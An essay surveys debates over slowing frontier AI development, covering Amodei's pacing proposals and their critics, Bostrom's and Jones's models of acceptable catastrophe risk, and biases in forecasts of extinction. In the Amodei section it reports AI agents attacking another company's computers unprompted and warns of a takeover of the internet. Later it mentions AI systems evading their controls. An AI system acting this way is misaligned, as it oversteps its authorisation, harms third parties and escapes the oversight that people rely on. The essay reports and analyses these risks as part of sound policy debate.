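Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. He shares some of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries, but wants to keep developing AI more slowly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he denied being a pessimist or "doomer". He described a future in which AI systems act as expert biologists, running whole research projects on their own. He thought they could increase the rate of the discoveries that drive medicine, such as new gene-editing tools, at least tenfold.

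Amodei expected great benefits from AI, but he talked mainly about the risks because he thought his effort would do more good there. He explained that market forces would bring about many of the benefits anyway, whereas people could greatly change how likely the dangers were. The same reasoning could apply to most existential risk research. Someone may study only what might go wrong because the rest seems likely to go well without their help. Amodei also wrote that "we need hope as well", because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people.

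For a long time, Amodei did not think slowing AI down was realistic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he warned against "doomerism", which he defined partly as the belief that doom is inevitable. He also called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur against anyone much more worried than Amodei was. The charge of pessimism can evidently come from people concerned about AI risk as well as from their opponents.

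By the summer, opinion within the AI companies was shifting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They hoped AI could create "a dramatically better future". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

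Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their AI models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

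He stressed that "pacing does not mean halting" and proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

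Amodei was still as hopeful about AI as before. In the same essay, he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Andreessen cites the same kind of loss as a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts that delay causes such losses, but thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

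He thinks the pause that thousands of people called for in a 2023 open letter would have made little sense at the time because AI models were still too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the value of a delay depends on what people can do with the time.

### What the critics replied

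Hardly any of the critics accused Amodei of hating technology, but several suspected him of having commercial motives. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving, because slowing down would protect the leading companies from competitors and talk of danger would be useful "hype & puffery" before they sold shares to the public. A few days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had similarly claimed that AI companies emphasised security problems because they planned to sell security products.

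In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because governments require banks to accept them. He thinks evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron. He adds that the evaluators would not be independent if Anthropic's own funders paid them well, and that they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned much less than the staff around them.

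This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluation, though a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Amodei (2026) partly answered the objection in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined possible legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Karpf could still point out that an AI company was helping to design the rules for its own industry.

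David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, asked why companies needed the government at all. He told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had paused training of its latest model for just over two weeks that summer, so companies can pause on their own for a short time. A long pause would be harder, because a company that stops for a year may lose its place to a less careful one. The Future of Humanity Institute's fourth reason includes the same worry about giving up a technology unilaterally.

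Countries face the same problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. It also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on the speed of AI development. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't. A data centre training a better AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

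Neither government welcomed the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

Other critics thought Amodei was too hopeful. In his November essay, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this more than he argued for it. Believing that choices matter rules out fatalism, but it leaves open how difficult the right choices will be.

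In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate that agreement. If China refused, he would want the work to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about whether researchers need a year or two to learn how to control superintelligent AI, or much longer.

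## How much risk of catastrophe is a great benefit worth?

Two people can agree on how much good a technology would do and how likely it is to kill everyone, and still disagree about whether to hurry. Their answers also depend on whose welfare they count and how quickly they think the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. So someone who wants to wait may expect as much good from the technology as someone who wants to hurry.

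### The price of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, first argued for settling space quickly, because stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that ten billion people could live around an average one. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster, and settling it one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could.

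Those lives would also be lost if humanity never settled the stars. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. Raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point gains about as much. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worth it if it lowers the risk by at least a millionth of a percentage point.

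Bostrom's conclusion holds under utilitarianism and many other views that add up the value of different lives and count future lives as much as present ones. But if we discount the future at 1% a year, a one-year delay reduces the future's value by about 1%, so it is worth waiting only about one year, instead of 10 million, to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

The argument also depends on the time of perils ending. At Thorstad's constant 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If most of that value depends on the new technology, a ten-year pause would lose up to 2.5% of the future's value, and would have to lower the risk by a couple of percentage points to be worthwhile.

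### If only living people count

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the conclusion would be different on a person-affecting view, on which the lives of existing people matter but creating new people does not. Existing people would each lose about 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct, but new technology might save some of them from dying of old age if it arrives in time. They have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying before the technology arrives.

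*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what this view implies for AI. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

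(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the limit at 33%. Bostrom's assumptions also imply a lower limit, about 44%, if people care 3% less about each successive year, even with the full 1,400 years.

These limits apply only if the choice is to launch now or never. If safety research is making superintelligence less dangerous, people may do better to wait. Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch when the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people now alive can expect the most years of life if the launch comes after 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is only eight months, and at 5% launching immediately is best.

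The wait is shorter when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when the initial risk is high and falls steadily but slowly.

A person who cares only about whether humanity survives would wait much longer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the danger of launching AI with the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits, and doesn't count ordinary deaths. The table applies both approaches to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The second row assumes, for illustration, that other existential risks total 0.1% a year.

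| Aim | Best time to launch | Risk at launch | People now alive who die before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most years of life for people now alive | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| Best chance that humanity survives | 38 years | 0.9% | 61% |

The two rows use the same facts about AI. They differ because people die at a rate of 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, while humanity as a whole faces a much smaller yearly risk. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors would accept even higher risks.

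Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study that system, and perhaps use it to speed up their work, so each month of the pause would reduce the risk more than a month of earlier research. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, if computers kept improving during a ban on training AI, progress after the ban could be dangerously sudden.

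Bostrom says the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* do not by themselves support any particular policy. One reader of the forum version expected people to quote it in favour of accelerating AI development anyway. A reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, at 58, had more to gain from a cure for ageing than most people. But in *Full speed ahead* he worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65, and called the case for accelerating it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A person can accept that their own survival matters and still reject Bostrom's estimate of how superintelligence would affect it.

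### How much is extra wealth worth?

Most new technologies are expected to make people richer, but wealth has diminishing returns. An extra $1,000 a year changes the life of a poor family but hardly affects a millionaire. Economists use the coefficient of relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and there is a limit to how much well-being extra consumption can add in total.

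Suppose, using invented numbers, that being alive at today's level of consumption is worth 5 units and being dead is worth 0. A new technology would multiply everyone's consumption by ten, but it might first kill everyone. If the extra consumption would raise well-being by G units, the technology is worth the gamble as long as the risk is below G/(5 + G).

With logarithmic utility, a tenfold increase in consumption adds 2.3 units, so a risk of up to 2.3/7.3, or about 32%, is acceptable. With risk aversion of 2, the same increase adds 0.9 units, and the limit falls to about 15%. The table gives the limits for other cases.

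| Consumption multiplied by | Risk aversion 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 32% | 21% | 15% | 9% |
| 100 | 48% | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| Unlimited | any risk short of certainty | 29% | 17% | 9% |

With risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth adds just one unit of utility, so it raises the acceptable risk only from about 15% to about 17%. An optimist who expects the technology to make everyone a thousand times richer should be hardly more willing to gamble than one who expects a tenfold increase. With logarithmic utility, the size of the promised benefit matters a great deal. So two people can disagree sharply about a risky technology because they value money differently, even if neither is more pessimistic than the other.

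### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but that each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. In his model, society chooses how many years to use it.

The answer depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death each year therefore costs about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth. At a 2% risk, the cost is 12%, and society should not use AI at all. If society does start, people get richer and their lives become more valuable relative to further growth. It should stop when the cost of another year's risk equals the benefit.

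With logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop after 40 years. By then consumption would be 55 times as high, but the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With risk aversion of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

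Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all.

In his second model, society either adopts AI and takes a single chance of extinction, rather than a yearly one, or does without AI and grows at 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI brings 10% growth, and if it brings a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. He also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

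| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The limits for infinite consumption are lower than in the illustration above, mainly because people in Jones's model will get much richer even without AI. With risk aversion of 2, this halves the acceptable risk from about 14% to 7%. Expecting a good future without a technology is therefore a reason to be cautious about it.

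In Jones's model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does when risk aversion is 2 or 3. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the risk of early death. This agrees with Bostrom's result for living people, but both results depend on medicine improving quickly. If AI brought great wealth but medicine improved slowly, the acceptable risk would be closer to 5% than 29%.

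In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also lengthens lives, caring more about the future can make people accept far more risk, because every later generation would live longer too. In his simplest example, the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

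This doesn't contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because the choices are different. Refusing the gamble in Jones's example means that nobody ever gets the longer lives, while waiting in Bostrom's argument only delays the benefits. If another century of research could make the same technology much safer, a utilitarian who counts all future generations should wait for it, even though people would live shorter lives for that century. Jones agrees that it may be best to delay AI for as long as people can still make it safer.

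### When faster growth lowers the risk

Jones assumes that people face no risk of extinction if they leave AI alone. But nuclear weapons already exist, and so do laboratories that could make dangerous pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run if the world is already dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk, which depends on the technology people have at a given time. Suppose humanity is in a stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts a hundred years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts fifty years, the total is about 4.9%. If progress stops, humanity stays in danger until a catastrophe happens. They imagine the world going back to 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to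 live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Going faster helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, whatever the speed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier one, the risk can fall because people spend more on safety as they get richer. But even under the model's best policy, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1. When it is 1 or less, people still want extra consumption too much for the risk to fall fast enough.

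They illustrate this with a simulation that uses a risk aversion of 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics. In the simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for good. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, humanity would skip ten years of risk, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

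By the standards of *Astronomical Waste*, 0.7 percentage points is a huge gain, but a modest mistake about which technologies to speed up could cancel it. The result assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together or that policy adjusts optimally. If neither holds, differential technological development is a safer aim than speeding up everything. In an extreme example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve at a fixed pace, and a large enough acceleration of risky technology makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible.

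Faster growth may also fail to reduce transition risk, which comes from developing new technology rather than having it. If each new experiment has a fixed chance of ending the world, running them twice as fast brings the risk forward but doesn't change the total. Slowing down wouldn't change it either, unless people used the time to make the experiments safer. Stopping would reduce it, because nobody would run the later experiments.

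Running many experiments at once could also make each one more dangerous, for example because regulators can't keep up. In that case, faster growth raises the transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate of growth may then be limited, but is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Whether their argument supports faster AI development therefore depends on which kind of risk AI mainly poses. AI is mostly a transition risk if the worst danger comes from building the first superintelligence, in which case building it sooner gives people less time to prepare. But if the worst danger is living for decades with AI that helps terrorists make pathogens, moving quickly to better defences could lower the total risk.

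Policy also has to respond to the danger. When Aschenbrenner's first draft appeared in 2019, one commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. Rich countries can fear each other as much as poor countries do, so growth need not make them more careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough.

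Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put their conclusion more cautiously in the abstract of a newer version, writing that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". This counts against stopping all progress, but it doesn't show that the present rate is too slow or that any particular technology should be developed faster.

### Uncertainty, inequality and consent

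These models take the odds of catastrophe as given. People disagree so deeply about the odds for AI that the number chosen largely determines the conclusion. Bostrom partly allows for this in a version of his model where the planner starts out unsure how dangerous the system is and learns from safety tests. The planner initially gives equal weight to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, while Ord's estimate for AI is only 10%. The tests can usually distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Both of those risks would be too high to accept in Jones's model, assuming risk aversion of 2 and no gain in lifespan.

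The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk of death either way, but only the first could end humanity. Jones notes that many people consider the two risks different, which could justify more caution. Some people would object more to the certain deaths, because someone would be choosing to kill hundreds of millions of people.

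Jones gives everyone the same consumption, which hides how much the acceptable risk depends on who gains. In the illustration with risk aversion of 2, a tenfold increase in consumption justified a risk of about 15%. If a tenth of the population receives the whole increase instead, their consumption rises to 91 times its old level, and average consumption still rises tenfold. But most of that wealth goes to people who already have more than they need, so society's acceptable risk falls to about 2%. The people who gain would still accept a risk of 16%, while the other nine-tenths have no reason to accept any.

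Poverty, by contrast, raises the risk worth accepting if poor people do share in the gains. Under Jones's formula, the average American should not use AI at a yearly risk of 2%. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much should want to use it for about five years, accepting a total risk of about 10%. Bostrom similarly argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay in his model. He thinks concern for relatives makes little difference overall, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

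Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse a risky operation without stopping another patient from having one. But if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone bears the risk, and a few companies or governments may make that decision for all of them. An 80-year-old who would accept a 30% risk and a 20-year-old who would accept only 1% can't both get their way. A planner could choose a level of risk by averaging their interests, but would still not have their permission to impose it.

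## Are estimates of catastrophe distorted by pessimism?

Jones and Bostrom assume a probability of catastrophe in their models, and changing it from 1% to 2% a year can reverse Jones's recommendation. Nobody has measured that probability. If the people who estimate it habitually expect the worst, they will recommend too much caution and make prevention look like a better use of money than it is.

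### Read-outs of confidence

In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that pessimism distorts estimates of catastrophe. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often humanity dies out, so he argues that giving an improbable disaster a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Records of smaller disasters don't help much. Researchers can plot past wars by size and find that very large ones are rare but not astronomically rare. But the largest wars are too few, and fit the curve too badly, for anyone to use it to estimate the chance of a still larger one.

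Pinker thinks estimates of catastrophic risk are usually too high. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call availability bias. A vivid story can therefore seem as probable as a real hazard, and each new story raises the total estimated risk. People also give bad possibilities more weight than good ones. Pinker adds that commentators who predict disaster can seem serious and responsible, while measured ones seem complacent and naive.

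These are good reasons to be suspicious of high estimates, but Pinker doesn't measure how much difference they make. They also don't show that the true probability is tiny. He complains about "exotic scenarios with minuscule or unknown probabilities", but we can't call a probability minuscule if it is unknown. The Future of Humanity Institute accepts that there is no rigorously scientific way to predict how people will use future technologies. It says we would still be wrong to infer that these technologies pose no risk, or to worry only about smaller dangers that are easy to quantify.

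The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When it asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the typical answer was a few per cent. When it asked for odds instead, and gave the odds of some rare events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the typical answer was far below one in a million. This supports Pinker's view that the figures are unreliable, but the wording of a question can evidently lower an estimate as well as raise it.

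Pinker also complains that people who argue AI could end humanity start with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). If an argument needs six independent assumptions, and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 26%. However, this applies only when the argument needs every assumption. Each additional separate route to disaster makes disaster more likely.

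*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what Lex Fridman's podcast guests said about the risks of AI into conclusions and their premises. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average, and optimistic ones had 5.47. If all the premises were necessary and each was 90% likely, the pessimistic conclusion would have a 54% chance of being right and the optimistic one 56%. The pessimists made longer arguments, but the difference is too small to discredit them. Koçak and colleagues suggest that the pessimists may have felt obliged to explain themselves more fully.

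### False alarms and failed predictions

Pinker argues that false alarms can be catastrophic themselves, not just a waste of money. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but Pinker says the fear set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. His other main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush justified partly by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no active programme.

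In both cases leaders exaggerated the threat from an enemy and responded with weapons. A government that exaggerates the threat from pandemics will probably buy too many vaccines, which wastes money but doesn't start a war. Pinker's examples are therefore better evidence against some responses to danger than against studying it. They also support Cremer and Kemp's worry that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify extreme measures.

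Failed predictions are a more direct reason to doubt the forecasters. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming among the things that "were supposed to" destroy civilisation, and says that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. It finds no such fears at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin, watching early balloons, hoped that the threat of attack from the air might convince rulers that war was foolish. Even in the late nineteenth century, the closest equivalent was some intellectuals' worry that coal would run out.

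Palladium suggests that these predictions may share a common pattern, separate from how plausible each one is. But a simpler explanation for the timing is that people may have become afraid because the danger was new. By the 1960s, two governments could have destroyed much of civilisation with nuclear weapons, which nobody in Franklin's day could have done with a balloon.

Some of the failures were plain mistakes. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he expected. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning saved the rest, because he had written that they would die despite any emergency programme. Pinker credits better farming, the spread of democracy, and people having fewer children once they escape poverty and illiteracy.

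Other failed predictions are harder to interpret. In the 1990s, programmers realised that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failing power stations and crashing planes, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. When the date came, very little went wrong. The programmers took the credit, but Pinker compares them to a man who sells elephant repellent and points to the absence of elephants. As he says, many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either.

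This is the right kind of evidence, since it compares people who took precautions with people who didn't. It isn't conclusive, though, because the countries that took the fewest precautions were often less dependent on computers, and they could use software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. The bug also caused real errors. A laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Most likely, some repairs were necessary and the predictions of collapse were greatly exaggerated.

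Successful prevention often looks like a false alarm, but we can sometimes tell the two apart. Scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer, then watched the layer begin to recover after the 1987 agreement to cut the gases responsible. Those measurements are evidence that the ozone hole was not a false alarm. Pinker himself counts the ozone hole among the global problems that people have dealt with.

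Even a clear prediction can be hard to score. In 2002 Rees predicted that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020, and Pinker later bet against him. COVID-19 caused more than a million casualties, but the winner depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which people still dispute.

The long list of failed predictions does harm, whoever is right about any one case. The Future of Humanity Institute says that "blustering doomsayers" wear out people's willingness to respond and make sensible work on existential risk look silly by association. Pinker agrees about the harm, but thinks existential risk researchers are adding to it.

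### Why an estimate might be too low

Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to count a prediction that came true. Suppose one person thinks the chance of extinction since 1945 has been 0.1% a year, and another thinks it has been 1%. Humanity's chance of surviving for 80 years would be 92% on the first estimate and 45% on the second. Survival therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten. Some philosophers think survival is even weaker evidence than this, because nobody could have observed extinction.

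The same problem doesn't arise for disasters that leave many survivors. People have recorded wars and plagues for thousands of years, and we can learn a good deal from these records about how often such disasters kill a given share of the population.

*red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a common argument that the base rate for human extinction is zero. Any species able to consider the question would find the same rate, so it is not evidence of how likely extinction is. Pinker gives a more useful comparison with other species. At least 99% of all species have died out, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That implies a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, which matches Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes but excludes any risk from human inventions.

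Psychologists have also found biases that could make people too hopeful. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their own prospects with those of their classmates. Most thought they were more likely than average to own a home, and less likely than average to get divorced or develop a drinking problem. This doesn't show that people underestimate the risk to humanity, because many people are optimistic about their own lives but pessimistic about their country, as Pinker points out in *Enlightenment Now*.

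People are also bad at responding to scale. In one experiment, researchers asked different groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who reacts to human deaths in this way will care too little about the difference between a disaster that kills millions and one that kills everyone. But this is a mistake about how bad a catastrophe would be, so it may not affect estimates of how likely one is.

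In a 2002 paper, Bostrom suggests that films and novels bias our estimates of probability by shaping our sense of which futures are realistic. They rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes. Pinker counts more than 250 end-of-the-world films and thinks they make catastrophe seem more likely. If Bostrom is right, they may also make people expect that some humans would survive.

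Experts can be too reassuring as well. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

Some of these biases raise people's estimates of the chance of extinction and others lower them, and nobody knows how strongly each one affects those estimates. So we can't tell from a list of biases whether the final figure is too high or too low.

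### Do worried people become the experts?

People who think extinction is a serious possibility are more likely to spend their careers studying it, so a high average estimate among existential risk researchers may mostly reflect who joined the field rather than what they found there. Similarly, most philosophers don't believe in God, but most philosophers of religion do, most likely because believers are more attracted to the subject.

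The post on the Effective Altruism Forum cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock to claim that experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own field. It adds that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. If so, a forecast that humanity will be fine in 2100 deserves no more trust than a forecast of disaster.

Some employees of AI companies are worried about AI, even though these companies might be expected to attract optimists, since few people want to build something they think will kill them. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called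 that figure "not unreasonable".

Prospect complains that the press hardly examined where such claims came from, because it assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Prospect also says that the industry's enthusiasts and doomsayers both proclaim how powerful AI is. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that AI developers have no framework for assigning these probabilities. It says that they may understand AI, but most know very little about the fields in which they expect the catastrophe to arise. For example, judging whether an engineered virus could kill everyone requires knowledge of biology.

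These objections are stronger against precise numbers than against the worry itself. A programmer who has watched an AI system evade its controls knows something important about the danger, even if they can't say whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 20%.

### What forecasters and researchers believe

One way to look for bias is to compare experts' estimates with those of people who have a record of good predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimates for 2100. The expert estimates for particular causes come from specialists in those subjects.

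| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about two for catastrophe, six for extinction, and a hundred for extinction from an engineered pathogen. They disagree most about the events with the least evidence, as one would expect if temperament partly shapes the estimates. But even the superforecasters put the chance of a disaster killing more than 800 million people at almost one in ten.

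The participants worked in teams and spent months reading each other's arguments, and the institute paid prizes for persuasive ones. The two groups still finished almost as far apart as they had started. In a follow-up on AI, the institute had eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics discuss their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But much of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, since the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other very bad outcome within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group.

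Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in the podcast interviews. Guests who disagreed about existential risk rarely disagreed about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final, and that guaranteeing safety would mean keeping an enormously complex program free of bugs for a century or more. This suggests that the disagreement isn't only a matter of mood, though gloomy people may find gloomy forecasts easier to believe. Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons people gave, which may not be their actual reasons.

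The superforecasters' record gives only limited reason to side with them, because it comes mostly from questions with answers a year or two away, where expecting little change is often right. One of the tournament's shorter-term questions was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and AI systems did it that summer. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. Across the short-term questions that had answers by 2025, people who did well gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction than the rest.

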